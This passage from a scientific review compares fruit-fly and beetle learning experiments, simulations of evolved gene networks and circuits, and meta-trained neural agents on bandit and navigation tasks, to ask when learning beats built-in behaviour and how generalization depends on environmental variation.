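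Dunlap and Stephens (2014), in *Experimental evolution of prepared learning*, therefore chose the selection pressures in advance. They paired quinine with colours and with odours, and varied the reliability of the two pairings in every combination. Selection improved learning about the reliable signals. After 40 generations, flies from populations with reliable odours learned better about odours than about colours, and flies from populations with reliable colours did the reverse.

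### Learning in a constant world

The simple rule predicts that learning should not evolve where the same choice is always right. Mery and Kawecki (2004), in *The Effect of Learning on Experimental Evolution of Resource Preference in Drosophila*, tested this by keeping the right fruit the same in every generation. Some populations always had to choose orange and others pineapple. Half of the populations for each fruit had a chance to learn, because the wrong fruit contained quinine at the start. Mery reports that learning improved even in this constant environment.

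A likely reason is that the flies began with the wrong inherited preferences. In tests before selection, they laid about 57% of their eggs on orange and about 40% on pineapple, so a fixed response was far from perfect in either case. The boundary assumes that the best fixed response already exists. Until selection has produced it, learners compete against a worse fixed response, so selection can favour learning even in an environment where it will eventually become unnecessary.

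Learning also changed how fast the inherited preference evolved, in opposite directions for the two fruits. Flies selected for orange evolved a weaker inherited preference if they could learn, while flies selected for pineapple evolved a stronger one. Kawecki suggests that the effect depended on the flies' initial preference. Among flies that already lean towards the right fruit, those with the weakest preference gain most from learning, so learning hides genetic differences and slows selection. Flies that lean strongly towards the wrong fruit may rarely sample the right one and so never discover that it is better. Learning then helps the less biased flies most, which exaggerates genetic differences and speeds up selection. Kawecki presents this as a hypothesis, since other explanations could fit the same results.

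### What a reliable cue does within one life

If reliable information makes learning more valuable, it should also make individual animals learn better, without any evolution. Caddy, Muñoz-Campos and colleagues (2025), in *The reliability of environmental cues shape learning and selection against deleterious alleles*, tested this with seed beetles. Females lay eggs on beans, and their larvae survive better if no competitors are already inside. To reach a patch of clean beans, females had to cross an area of beans carrying two to four eggs of another species.

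Each female made five runs of ten minutes. Before each run, Caddy and colleagues gave her clean beans, beans with more than ten eggs, or no beans. The clean beans correctly indicated that good beans were available, while the heavily infested ones were misleading. Females given the correct information learned the location of the patch faster and placed their eggs more accurately.

Their larvae survived better as a result, including those with harmful genes. Caddy and colleagues estimate that natural selection was about 30% weaker with the reliable cue. In a model based on these data, populations that always receive good information accumulate harmful genes, because good egg placement hides the genes' effects. Such populations would compete badly in an unpredictable environment.

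The experiment supports one part of the argument, that reliable cues make an existing ability to learn more useful. It did not run over multiple generations, so it cannot show that such cues cause learning to evolve. The false cue may also have changed what the females were willing to accept, since a bean with two eggs looks fairly good after beans with ten. Caddy and colleagues had predicted this effect.

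### Copying others

An animal can avoid much trial and error by copying others, but the information it copies may be out of date. Arbon, Boogert and colleagues (2025), in *The flexibility of social learning and its conservation implications in mammals*, note that learning from others early in life is beneficial only if present conditions predict later ones. Some animals adjust whom they copy. Young zebra finches normally learn from their parents, but when experimenters increase their stress during development, which could be a sign of poor parenting, they learn from other adults.

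Earlier models generally find that social learning, like learning in general, does best at intermediate rates of change. If the world changes too fast, the older generation's behaviour no longer works. *The form of uncertainty affects selection for social learning* (Turner, Moya and colleagues, 2023) reviews this work and adds a simulation in which every individual learns by trial and error. Some individuals also inherit a tendency to begin life with preferences copied from a successful member of the previous generation.

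The individuals choose repeatedly among $B$ behaviours, one of which yields a reward more often than the others. Before each generation, with probability $u$, the simulation redraws the best behaviour at random. Copying was less likely to take over the population when the environment changed often, but a larger number of behaviours made it more likely, even under frequent change.

A short calculation suggests why. If the older individual had found the best behaviour, copying it is right with probability $1 - u + u/B$, while a newcomer's random guess is right with probability $1/B$. The copier's head start is the difference,

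$$(1-u)\left(1 - \frac{1}{B}\right).$$

When the best behaviour is picked afresh in half of all generations, the head start from copying is 0.25 with two behaviours and 0.45 with ten. Copying is more valuable with ten because a guess is less likely to be right.

The simulation is compatible with the earlier finding about intermediate rates. Turner and colleagues deliberately left out environments so stable that genes could fix the behaviour, so their results cover only the range in which faster change makes copying less useful. Copying gave individuals a starting point, but they still learned by trial and error, which let them recover when that starting point was wrong.

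### What learning costs

The cost $c$ is the least well-measured part of the boundary. Every learner is at a disadvantage while it is inexperienced. Bumblebees need practice before they can handle a new kind of flower efficiently, and some young birds die because they have not yet learned to find food. Other costs come from using the ability to learn or simply from having it.

Mery tested whether repeated learning harms flies by giving some a learning task every day and keeping others in similar conditions with nothing to learn. The flies given the daily task laid fewer eggs and became worse at learning. Very frequent change within a lifetime may therefore select against learning because it requires animals to learn repeatedly, as well as because it makes experience unreliable.

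To measure how merely having the ability affects survival, Mery and Kawecki raised larvae from the selected and control populations in separate vials, each shared with larvae of a white-eyed strain. With plenty of food, the two groups did equally well. With little food, flies from the control populations made up about 80% of the survivors in their vials, but flies from the selected populations made up only about 55%. Crosses between the selected populations did no better, which rules out inbreeding as the cause. The larvae had never had to learn anything about fruit and quinine, so the ability lowered the selected larvae's survival even though they had not used it.

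The flies selected for learning also had shorter lives than the controls, by 15% in females and 10% in males. Kawecki doubts that this matters much in nature, where flies rarely live long enough to age. Conversely, populations selected for slower ageing learned poorly, as did populations selected to survive on very poor food. But the flies selected for learning developed as fast as the controls, grew as large and laid as many eggs when young, and other experiments found no trade-off between learning and resistance to parasites.

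These figures cannot simply replace $c$. The harm to larvae depends on how much food they have, and during selection the larvae grew at low density. The flies also bred at 14 days old, so a shorter life would have made little difference. Both disadvantages were therefore probably small while the flies' learning improved, and learning might evolve more slowly in the wild. An accident with insecticide interrupted selection for five generations, and some of the improvement disappeared. A disadvantage to learning would explain this loss, but the accident also shrank several populations, which may have lost useful genes by chance.

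For plasticity in general, the evidence of a burden is weaker still. Burton and colleagues cite an analysis of many studies that found little or no relationship between how plastic organisms are and how well they do in stable environments. They suggest that the speed of a plastic response may be more of a burden than its size, because a fast response requires machinery that an organism has to maintain even when not using it. The fly results are at least compatible with this, since selection made the flies learn faster without raising the level they could eventually reach. Dunlap's laboratory had kept some of its evolved flies to study such burdens, but according to Cognition on the Wing's *Experimental evolution of cognition*, it lost them when it closed during the pandemic.

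## Evolved gene networks that handle environments they never met

Fruit flies selected on orange and pineapple also learned better about apple and tomato, so selection can improve performance on problems that a population has never faced. Computer simulations can test the limits of this effect, because researchers choose every environment and can hold some back for testing, much as they do with a transformer's tasks. Most of the simulated organisms in this section neither learn nor respond to cues. Such a population adapts to a new environment only once a helpful mutation has arisen, so researchers test whether varied past environments make helpful mutations more common. Biologists call the capacity to produce helpful variation evolvability.

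### Goals built from the same parts

Parter, Kashtan and Alon (2008), in *Facilitated Variation*, evolved small logic circuits with up to 12 gates, four inputs and one output. A genome of 104 bits described the wiring, and a circuit's fitness was the share of the 16 possible inputs for which it gave the right output. One of the goals was

$$G_1 = (x \text{ XOR } y) \text{ OR } (w \text{ XOR } z),$$

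where XOR is true if its two inputs differ. Two other goals replaced one of the XORs with EQ, which is true if the inputs are the same. Some populations of 5,000 circuits evolved towards a single goal for 100,000 generations. For others, the goal switched among the three every 20 generations.

Replacing one XOR with EQ reverses the right answer for 8 of the 16 inputs. Populations with switching goals still came to adapt to each switch quickly, often within one generation and usually through one or two mutations. Populations from a constant environment needed about a dozen times as many generations and about five times as many mutations.

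The difference came from the effects of mutations. Under switching goals, the circuits developed a separate module for each part of the goal, along with a few positions in the genome that Parter and colleagues call genetic triggers. A mutation at a trigger turned an XOR module into an EQ module without changing the rest of the circuit. In general, compared with mutations in circuits from a constant environment, mutations in these circuits changed the module they occurred in slightly more and changed other modules only about a quarter as much.

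The results so far show memory, because the population had met all three goals many times. Parter and colleagues then tested new goals on populations that began with equal numbers of genomes from constant and switching environments. If neither kind had an advantage, each should take over in half the runs. When the new goal recombined familiar parts, as $(x \text{ EQ } y) \text{ OR } (w \text{ EQ } z)$ would, descendants of the genomes from switching environments took over in about 75% of runs. When one part was unfamiliar, such as an AND in place of an XOR, they took over in about 70%. When the goal was a random function, neither kind had an advantage.

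The new goals on which the circuits did well all had the same form as the old ones: one function of $x$ and $y$, another of $w$ and $z$, and a third that combines the two results. Only 520 of the 65,536 possible functions of four inputs have this form, so the circuits generalized to a small part of the possible goals.

A second model gave weaker results. Its genomes were RNA sequences, and its goals were shapes for the molecule to fold into. When the goal changed, individual loops in the shape opened or closed. Sequences that evolved in switching environments won about 68% of the competitions on new combinations of loops, but had no significant advantage when one of the loops was of a new kind.

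Variation alone did not produce generalization. When the goals were unrelated functions, populations usually found no genome that could switch between them quickly. Some unrelated pairs happened to have solutions a few mutations apart, and populations learned to switch between those, but these populations adapted very poorly to new goals. The ability to generalize was also easy to lose. When Parter and colleagues took populations that had evolved under switching goals, held the goal constant and penalized large circuits, the populations lost most of their useful variation within a few tens of generations, because circuits that can switch usually have more gates than a single goal requires.

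### Three targets and their accidental correlations

Overfitting means fitting the training examples so closely that performance on new ones suffers. In *How evolution learns to generalise*, Kouvaris, Clune and colleagues (2017) asked whether evolution can overfit to past environments, and whether the remedies used in machine learning would help.

Their organism is a gene regulatory network, a set of genes whose products raise or lower one another's activity. The genotype has two parts. One is a list $G$ of starting activity levels. The other is a matrix $B$ of regulatory interactions. Development applies $B$ to the activity levels repeatedly until they settle into an adult pattern of pluses and minuses. The fit between the adult pattern $P$ and the current target $S$ is

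$$b = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{P \cdot S}{N}\right),$$

where $N$ is the number of traits. The simulation follows a single genotype and keeps a mutation only if it raises fitness in the current environment. Because $B$ changes much more slowly than $G$, it can accumulate information over many environments while $G$ follows the latest one.

Each target is an insect-like creature with four features, such as front wings and antennae. Each feature has four traits, and two settings of those traits are useful. For the front wings, $++--$ means present and $--++$ means absent. Two settings for each of four features give 16 useful creatures. Kouvaris and colleagues count eight of them as the class to be learned and set aside the other eight, which are the same patterns with every sign reversed. The networks evolved on three targets from the class.

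With only three targets, selection is prone to overfitting. The traits within a feature always go together in the same way, so a mutation that strengthens the right link between them helps in every environment. Different features are independent across the whole class, but their correlation over three targets can never be zero. Two features either keep the same relation in all three targets, which is a correlation of $\pm 1$, or in only two, which is a correlation of $\pm 1/3$. Selection therefore builds links between features that reflect only which three targets happened to come up.

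### Overfitting to past environments

Kouvaris and colleagues first varied how often the target changed, over a total of 24 million generations.

| Generations per target | What development came to produce |
|---|---|
| 2 | One compromise pattern, with the commonest value of each trait |
| 40,000 | All three past targets and, less often, three new ones from the class |
| 2 million | The first two targets |
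| 4 million | The first target only |

An intermediate rate gave the best memory and some generalization, but no rate produced the whole class. To see what happened over time, Kouvaris and colleagues changed the target every 20,000 generations and measured two errors. They developed 5,000 random starting patterns through a fixed $B$ and compared the frequency $O_i$ of each adult pattern with the frequency $E_i$ it should have:

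$$\chi^2 = \sum_i \frac{(O_i - E_i)^2}{E_i}.$$

The ideal is an equal mixture of the three past targets for the training error, and of the whole class for the test error. A network that produced only the three past targets, equally often, would have a test error of about 1.67.

Training and test error both fell at first, but then test error rose while training error kept falling. The same happens in transformers that learn ridge regression and later replace it with stored tasks. No selection pressure preserved the ability to produce creatures that no environment had yet favoured.

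### Noise and costly connections

Kouvaris and colleagues tried three remedies. One was to add random noise to the target in every generation, which makes its details harder to fit. The other two charged the organism for its regulatory connections, so that fitness became

$$f = b - \lambda c,$$

with $c$ equal to either the average squared strength of the connections or their average absolute strength. In machine learning these penalties are known as $L_2$ and $L_1$ regularization. The squared cost favours weak connections and the absolute cost favours few connections.

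| Condition | Test error over time |
|---|---|
| No noise, no cost | Falls, then rises |
| Noisy targets | Falls to 0.34 and rises much later |
| Cost on strong connections ($L_2$) | Falls to a similar level and stays there |
| Cost on every connection ($L_1$) | Falls to 0 |

With the $L_1$ cost, the network evolved on three members of the class and could then produce the entire class, including a creature that development could not produce in any other condition. According to the preprint of the study, *How Evolution Learns to Generalise* (2015), this creature had, for each trait, the value that was rarer among the three targets.

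The accidental correlations may explain why the two costs differ so much. An $L_1$ cost shrinks every connection by the same amount, regardless of its strength. This can eliminate a link between features, which is supported by a correlation of only $1/3$, while leaving a link within a feature in place. An $L_2$ cost shrinks each connection in proportion to its strength, so it weakens both kinds of link but removes neither. If two features had kept the same relation in all three targets, the link between them would have been indistinguishable from a genuine rule, and the $L_1$ cost could not have removed it selectively.

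Kouvaris and colleagues also measured how fast the networks adapted. They fixed $B$, let only $G$ evolve, and counted the generations needed to reach each target in the class. Networks evolved with any of the three remedies adapted faster than the network evolved without one, and the $L_1$ network was much faster.

Each remedy had to be strong enough to prevent overfitting but weak enough to let the network learn. The $L_1$ penalty gave zero test error over a range of strengths around $\lambda = 0.22$, but at 0.4 the network did no better than before it had evolved. Weight decay, which lowered the task-diversity threshold in transformers, is also an $L_2$ penalty.

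Penalizing complexity helped here, whereas penalizing large circuits destroyed evolvability in Parter and colleagues' experiment, probably because their goal had stopped changing. When targets vary, the simplest network that serves all of them has to represent what they share, but once the goal is fixed, a smaller circuit can drop everything that goal does not need.

### Plasticity that selection opposes

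An organism that could sense its environment would not have to wait for a mutation. *On the evolutionary origin of discrete phenotypic plasticity* adds a sensor gene to a similar network. The gene evolves into a switch between adult forms, so one genotype can produce any of them.

Rago, Kouvaris and colleagues (2019), in *How adaptive plasticity evolves when selected against*, used a simpler organism to study when such responses evolve. Its trait is

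$$P = a + bC,$$

where $C$ is a cue from the environment, $a$ is an inherited baseline and $b$ is the strength of the response. There are ten environments, each with its own cue and its own best trait value, $6 - 2C$. The ideal genotype is therefore $a = 6$ and $b = -2$. Plasticity has a cost of $0.1|b|$, in the same units as the distance from the best trait value.

The ideal plastic genotype loses 0.2 in every environment. A fixed trait set to the average best value would miss by about 1.6 on average, so plasticity is far better over the long run. But within any one environment, a fixed trait with exactly the right value loses nothing, so it beats the plastic genotype. If each individual meets only one environment, selection within a generation always favours removing the plasticity once the trait is right.

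Rago and colleagues found that plasticity still evolved when the environment changed every generation, but not when it changed every 4,000 generations. With the slower change, the population adapted to each environment in turn, and its average response strength was zero.

Two environments are enough to show the mechanism. Suppose the cues are 3 and 1, so the best trait values are 0 and 4, and the population starts with a trait fixed at 2.

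1. At cue 3 the trait has to fall. A change in $b$ moves it three times as far as an equal change in $a$, so selection acts three times as strongly on $b$. Say $a$ falls by 0.1 and $b$ by 0.3.
2. At cue 1 the trait has to rise, and the two numbers have equal effects. Say both rise by 0.1.
3. After both environments, $a$ is back at 2 and $b$ is $-0.2$.

The response has moved in the right direction, even though selection only improved the trait in the current environment. The cost of plasticity is too small to stop this shift while the trait is far from its target.

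If the environment lasts long enough, a second phase follows. At cue 3, the genotypes $a = 6$, $b = -2$ and $a = 0$, $b = 0$ both produce the ideal trait of 0, but the second carries no fitness penalty. Selection moves the population from the first towards the second and erases the plasticity before the environment changes again. Fast change prevents this because the population never finishes adapting.

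The usual explanation for such plasticity is that plastic lineages do better over many environments and eventually replace the others. Rago and colleagues tested this by repeating the simulation with a single genotype, accepting or rejecting each mutation to it, so that no lineages could compete. The outcomes were the same. They propose that plasticity depends instead on the amount of genetic change per environment, which they call the learning rate. If so, smaller mutations should allow plasticity to evolve even when the environment changes slowly.

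| Generations per environment | Typical mutation size | Competing lineages | Plasticity evolves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | yes | yes |
| 4,000 | 0.01 | yes | no |
| 4,000 | 0.0001 | yes | yes, slowly |
| 40,000 | 0.01 | no | no |
| 40,000 | 0.00001 | no | yes, slowly |

This is strong evidence for the mechanism within the model, since the environments and the costs stayed the same. It also shows that the boundary between fixed and learned behaviour, which compares long-run payoffs, does not always predict which will evolve. Rago and colleagues calculated that plasticity had the higher long-run payoff in every row of the table, yet efficient selection failed to reach it in two of them.

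Very fast change had the opposite effect on Kouvaris and colleagues' networks, which settled on a compromise pattern, probably because they received no cue about the current environment. Without one, an organism in a rapidly changing world can do no better than perform well on average.

### How many environments it takes

None of these studies measured how generalization depends on the number of past environments.

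- Parter and colleagues used two to four goals in their main examples. They did vary the number of goals, but only to measure its effect on genetic diversity within the population, which fell as the number rose.
- Kouvaris and colleagues used three targets throughout, and varied the rate of change, the noise and the cost of connections.
- Rago and colleagues used ten environments throughout, and varied the rate of change and the size of mutations.

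None of these studies found a sharp threshold in the number of environments, and none was designed in a way that could have revealed one. The effect of how fast environments change either looks gradual or shifts at a point the studies didn't locate. Parter and colleagues report that switching times across several orders of magnitude worked. Multiplying the number of generations per environment by the mutation size gives a rough idea of how far a genotype can move between changes. In Rago and colleagues' results, plasticity evolved when this product was 0.01 or 0.4 and failed to evolve when it was 40 or 400, but they tested no values between 0.4 and 40.

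Rago and colleagues' model could not show a switch from a stored list to a general rule, because its genotype has only two numbers, which define a straight line and cannot hold ten separate responses. Two environments would be enough to determine the line, which then gives the right trait for cues the population has never met. In this model, a population that doesn't evolve the general rule adapts to the latest environment instead, whereas a transformer can keep its whole list of tasks.

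Szilágyi, Szabó and colleagues (2020), in *Phenotypes to remember*, come closest to varying the number of tasks. They counted how many developmental pathways, each leading from a particular embryo to a particular adult, a gene network can store. The capacity grew linearly, by about two to six pathways for every hundred genes. Above that capacity, conflicts between pathways made some adult forms unreachable. But a formula set these networks' connections, and the patterns were random, so there was no general rule to discover when storage failed. Szilágyi and colleagues also evolved networks, but they used three environments and left generalization as an open question.

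### Hand-picked targets and small networks

The most serious objection is that the modellers built the structure that allows generalisation into the environments. Parter and colleagues chose goals with shared parts, then tested the circuits on goals with the same parts. Kouvaris and colleagues raise a similar objection in their preprint, where they describe the targets in earlier studies as "carefully chosen" to contain no correlations between modules. Their own three targets do contain such correlations, which makes the problem harder, but the class still consists of independent features, which suit an $L_1$ cost. They accept that the bias this cost introduces does not guarantee generalisation in other environments. For example, if wings were useful only together with a tail, the $L_1$ cost might remove an important link.

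The choice of targets also affects how many are needed. Four targets can be chosen so that all correlations between features are exactly zero, which would leave a network no accidental ones to overfit. The number of environments is therefore hard to interpret unless we know how they were selected, just as $M$ alone does not describe the diversity of regression tasks.

Parter and colleagues reply that natural environments share parts. An animal in a new habitat still has to digest food, avoid predators and reproduce, and cells in different tissues still have to stick together and exchange signals. The failure on random goals also supports their argument, since they claim only that evolution generalizes to environments with a familiar structure. This answers the charge of circularity, but simulations cannot establish how much structure real environments share.

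The organisms are also very simple. Szilágyi and colleagues object to coding an inactive gene as $-1$, as in networks like those of Kouvaris and colleagues, because a gene product cannot have a negative concentration and an absent product should have no effect. They evolved networks of 100 genes whose activity levels could not fall below zero, and the networks still learned three pathways. So storage does not depend on the unrealistic coding, but nobody has repeated the $L_1$ result without it. A different problem for Rago and colleagues is that the evidence that plasticity in itself reduces fitness is weak. They answer that misleading cues or an imperfect response would create the same conflict between short-term and long-term fitness, and that plasticity evolves anyway if there is no such conflict.

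*Evolutionary Connectionism* argues that the link between learning and evolution is "much more than a superficial analogy", because selection on the interactions between genes follows the same rule as learning from correlations. The simulations support this for model networks, where remedies for overfitting had the effects learning theory predicts. Parter and colleagues suggest testing real organisms by comparing species from varied and constant environments. If they are right, species from constant environments should have lost much of their ability to produce useful variation.

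## Trained agents that learn, or do not learn, during their lifetime

The organisms in those simulations could at most respond to a cue by an inherited rule. A network with a memory can also use its own experience, or ignore it. In *Learning Not to Learn*, Lange and Sprekeler (2020) trained such networks by gradient descent to find out when learning does better than a built-in choice. They took the question from Stephens's 1991 argument and the fruit-fly experiments of Dunlap and Stephens, and wanted a method that would also work where nobody can calculate the best strategy. Their networks were small and recurrent, as was usual in 2020, and later work has used much larger models.

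### Two time scales in one network

Each network was an LSTM. At every step it received its last action, the reward that followed and the time elapsed. Its weights stayed fixed during a lifetime, so it could store what it learned only in its internal activity. Between lifetimes, gradient descent adjusted the weights to increase the total reward per lifetime. Each lifetime took place in a new environment.

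The changes to the weights over 30,000 lifetimes correspond to evolution, and the changes in activity within one lifetime correspond to learning. Researchers call this meta-learning, or learning to learn. The name is slightly misleading because training selects only for total reward, so it will produce a network that ignores its experience if that network gets more reward.

### One safe arm and one uncertain arm

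The main task is a bandit, a repeated choice between options ("arms") with unknown payoffs, named after slot machines. A lifetime consists of $T$ pulls. One arm always pays 0. The other pays a noisy reward $r$ around an average $\mu$ that is fixed within a lifetime and differs between lifetimes:

$$\mu \sim \mathcal{N}(-1, \sigma_p^2), \qquad r \sim \mathcal{N}(\mu, \sigma_l^2).$$

The spread $\sigma_p$ sets how much environments differ. The safe arm is almost always better when $\sigma_p$ is far below 1, but each arm is better about half the time when it is far above 1. The noise $\sigma_l$ sets how many pulls it takes to tell which arm is better. Since the uncertain arm loses 1 per pull on average, the best built-in choice is always the safe arm.

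A learner pulls the uncertain arm $n$ times, estimates $\mu$, and then stays with whichever arm looks better. Its expected total is

$$-n + (T-n)\,\mathbb{E}\left[\mu \cdot \mathbf{1}(\hat\mu > 0)\right], \qquad \hat\mu = \frac{-1/\sigma_p^2 + n\bar r/\sigma_l^2}{1/\sigma_p^2 + n/\sigma_l^2},$$

where $\bar r$ is the average reward seen so far and $\mathbf{1}(\hat\mu > 0)$ is 1 if the estimate is positive and 0 otherwise. The estimate shrinks towards $-1$, much as ridge regression shrinks towards zero. The first term of the total is the price of exploring, and the second is what the learner gains afterwards.

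The policy with the best $n$, which Lange and Sprekeler call Bayes-optimal, is the best only among policies that fix the number of exploratory pulls in advance. An agent that could stop exploring after a few bad results would benefit from learning in somewhat more environments.

### Why a short life can make learning a mistake

A simpler bandit makes the effect of lifetime easy to calculate. Suppose the uncertain arm pays $+2$ on every pull in a quarter of lifetimes and $-2$ in the rest. It still averages $-1$, but there is no noise, so one pull reveals which kind of lifetime this is. An agent that spends its first trial exploring expects

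$$-1 + (T-1) \times \tfrac14 \times 2 .$$

| Trials in a lifetime | Always take the safe arm | Explore once, then choose |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | −0.5 |
| 20 | 0 | +8.5 |

With two trials, a quarter of the explorers earn 4 and the others lose 2. With 20 trials, that quarter earn 40 and the others still lose only 2. The first pull is equally informative in both cases, but in the short life only one trial remains to use the information. The two strategies do equally well at three trials.

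Learning requires a longer lifetime when there is more noise. In Lange and Sprekeler's bandit with $\sigma_p = 2$, a single exploratory pull is worthwhile in lifetimes of at least four trials if there is no noise, and of at least seven if the noise is $\sigma_l = 2$.

A built-in choice can therefore be best even when it is often wrong, if a better one would take too long to find. Lange and Sprekeler conclude that hard-coded behaviour should include what is too complex to learn in a reasonable time, as well as what always works.

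### How sharp the boundary is

Lange and Sprekeler calculated the best number of exploratory pulls for many combinations of spread and noise. Learning is best in one region of these combinations and always taking the safe arm is best in the other, with an abrupt boundary between them. Longer lifetimes enlarge the region where learning is best.

The formula shows where the abruptness comes from. These are the expected totals for a lifetime of 100 pulls with $\sigma_p = 2$:

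| Exploratory pulls | Noise $\sigma_l = 9$ | Noise $\sigma_l = 10$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | −0.8 | −1.3 |
| 4 | +0.1 | −1.1 |
| 8 | +1.1 | −0.7 |
| 16 | −1.4 | −3.4 |

Two exploratory pulls lower the payoff and reveal too little to act on, so the payoff has one peak at zero pulls and another at seven or eight. When the noise rises from 9 to 10, the second peak drops below the first, and the best policy jumps from eight exploratory pulls to none. Near this transition, the two peaks are almost equally high, so an agent that adopts the wrong strategy loses little.

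To measure how much the trained networks explored, Lange and Sprekeler tested them on bandits in which the uncertain arm always averaged $-1$, and counted how often they pulled it. As the theory predicted, the networks fell into two regimes, and the boundary between them moved with lifetime. Lange and Sprekeler compared the networks with the theory visually, using heat maps, and did not quantify the remaining difference. Each point on the map of trained networks is an average over five training runs, which could hide differences between individual networks.

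Such differences exist near the boundary. Lange and Sprekeler trained 1,000 networks with different random seeds for a lifetime of 100 pulls, under conditions where learning was slightly better. Some never pulled the uncertain arm, while the rest explored to widely varying degrees. Training therefore left some networks at the lower of the two peaks, presumably because exploring a little is worse than not exploring at all, even though exploring more is better. Away from the boundary, all 1,000 networks adopted similar strategies.

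In a network that learned, internal activity settled into one of two states, depending on which arm was better. In a network that did not learn, it settled into a single state, and the network chose the safe arm even in lifetimes where the other arm would have given more reward.

### Three goals in a grid

The second experiment was a navigation task on a $6 \times 6$ grid with three invisible goals. The goal with the smallest reward was always in the same place. The one with the medium reward could be in any of 5 places, and the one with the largest in any of 11 places along the far edges. The goals did not move during an agent's lifetime, and an agent that reached one collected the reward and returned to its starting corner. It could therefore search for a good goal once and then walk straight to it repeatedly.

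Agents trained with short lifetimes walked repeatedly to the small, certain reward. Those with longer lifetimes searched for the medium reward, and those with still longer lifetimes searched for the largest. As lifetimes grew, the agents adopted a series of strategies that each took longer to yield a reward, rather than switching at one point from not learning to learning.

Agents that had found the large reward took a shorter path to it on later trips. Near the end of life, when there was no time for another trip, they switched to the small reward nearby. They had evidently learned to take the remaining time into account, which the elapsed-time input made possible. But their strategies transferred poorly to shorter or longer lifetimes, and the agents earned less reward per step the more the test lifetime differed from the training lifetime.

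None of these environments changed during an agent's lifetime. Lange and Sprekeler suspect that in a changing environment, how long conditions stay similar would have an effect like that of lifetime length, but they did not test this.

### Environments that last for more episodes

*Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration* (Rentschler and Roberts, 2025) varied how long an environment lasts for a much larger agent, a pretrained language model with 3 billion weights. The model was fine-tuned to choose actions in a three-armed bandit and in Frozen Lake, a small grid with holes to avoid. After every episode, the environment either stayed the same or was replaced, lasting 1, 3, 10 or 30 episodes on average. The scores below run from 0 for random choices to 1 for an agent that knows the environment. Thompson sampling is a standard exploration method that picks each arm with a probability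 equal to its estimated chance of being the best.

| Average episodes per environment | Bandit: trained agent | Bandit: Thompson sampling | Frozen Lake: trained agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.70 | 0.61 | 0.67 |
| 10 | 0.51 | 0.34 | 0.44 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.09 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.04 | −0.07 | −0.05 |

When environments lasted one episode on average, the agent did no better than chance. Rentschler and Roberts conclude that exploration disappears without recurring structure. The scores alone are weak evidence for this, because Thompson sampling always explores and its scores fall too. They do show that learning is less valuable when there is less time to use it. The decline is gradual, probably because this bandit has no safe arm. The three arms are equally good before any experience, so a first exploratory pull earns as much on average as a built-in choice.

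Performance also depended on context length. In the bandit, the agent still scored 0.55 with a context of 64 tokens but fell to chance with 32. In Frozen Lake, where episodes are longer, its score had already dropped from 0.67 with 1,024 tokens to 0.12 with 256.

The bandit agents explored about as successfully when training gave no weight to later episodes, even though exploration should then have had no value. Rentschler and Roberts attribute this to the way the network's choices vary when it has little evidence, which resembles Thompson sampling. In Frozen Lake, a harder task, the same change lowered the score from 0.67 to 0.41. Agents can therefore explore without being trained to value later rewards, but in Frozen Lake they explored better when those rewards counted.

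### More environments, slower adaptation

Unlike those two studies, *Towards Large-Scale In-Context Reinforcement Learning by Meta-Training in Randomized Worlds* (Wang, Shao and colleagues, 2025) limited the agents to a fixed list of $M$ environments, with $M$ from 100 to 128,000. Each environment was a random decision problem with 16 states and 5 actions, and the network had to infer its transitions and rewards from experience. Each of the four training sets contained 128,000 sequences, so a smaller $M$ meant more sequences per environment.

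They trained the networks to predict the best action at each step, and measured how far experience within a sequence reduced the prediction loss from its starting level:

| Environments ($M$) | Largest reduction, familiar environments | Largest reduction, new environments | Steps to an 80% reduction, new environments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | over 81.0% | 17.9% | not reached |
| 1,000 | over 65.4% | 38.0% | not reached |
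| 10,000 | at least 86.6% | 84.4% | 3,900 |
| 128,000 | at least 84.5% | at least 84.8% | 5,100 |

The large change occurs between 1,000 and 10,000 environments, but there are no measurements in between to show how abrupt it is. The network trained on 128,000 environments was more general but slower in familiar environments, where it needed 5,200 steps to reach an 80% reduction, compared with 880 for the network trained on 100. It was slower because it had to learn even familiar environments largely afresh, whereas the network trained on 100 could recognize an environment it had stored. The network trained on 100 would therefore do better in a life of 1,000 steps spent only in familiar environments.

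Here too, performance in new environments peaked and then declined. The peak came after 2,000 training iterations with 100 environments, 14,000 with 1,000 and 72,000 with 10,000. Each tenfold increase in the number of environments, $M$, multiplied the iterations needed to reach the peak by five to seven, compared with about three under the law that Raventós and colleagues found for regression. With 128,000 environments, performance had not begun to decline when training stopped at 80,000 iterations.

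The kind of environment mattered as well as the number. A network trained on these problems reached 91.8% of the best possible performance on a simulated pendulum that was absent from its training, while one trained on problems from an older, easier generator scored 0%. On new problems from the older generator, the second network scored 99.0% and the first scored 85.9%.

These networks learned by imitating correct actions, so training never made them give up reward for information. Their results show how the number of environments affects the ability to learn, but they don't test whether an agent would give up reward to explore. *Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL* (2026) uses reward to train language models on games such as Minesweeper and Blackjack, then tests them on different games, including Mastermind. Each training game has 512 versions,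 so $M$ could mean the number of games or the number of versions.

### Spread and length of experience

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Context and Diversity Matter*, separated the effect of the number of training environments from the effect of how widely they vary. Their networks are world models, which predict what will happen next and do not choose actions. One task was to predict the motion of a pole balanced on a cart, with gravity, masses and pole length differing between environments. Training on 8,000 environments from a narrow range worked about as well as training on 16 from a wide range, and both worked much worse than training on 8,000 from the wide range. For about the first ten steps, a network trained on 4 environments predicted those four better than the most broadly trained network did.

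They also trained networks on images from walks through mazes, varying the number of mazes and the length of each walk while keeping the total number of images the same. The scores below, in decibels, measure how closely the predicted next image matches the real one, and higher is better.

| Training data | New mazes, after 1 step | New mazes, after 100 steps | New mazes, after 10,000 steps | Familiar mazes, after 10,000 steps |
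|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 mazes, walks of 10,000 steps | 17.54 | 20.96 | 21.52 | 26.00 |
| 32,000 mazes, walks of 10,000 steps | 16.37 | 23.17 | 24.65 | 25.05 |
| 32,000 mazes, walks of 100 steps | 18.45 | 19.63 | 20.31 | 20.48 |

With long walks, training on more mazes nearly closed the gap in performance between familiar and new mazes. Short walks also closed the gap, but the network performed poorly in both. After one step in a new maze, the network trained on short walks made the best predictions, but it improved by less than 2 decibels over the next 9,999 steps. The network trained on the same number of mazes with long walks improved by more than 8 decibels. This difference had already appeared by step 100, within the length of the short training walks, so difficulty with unfamiliar lengths does not fully explain it.

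## Where the two kinds of case agree and where they differ

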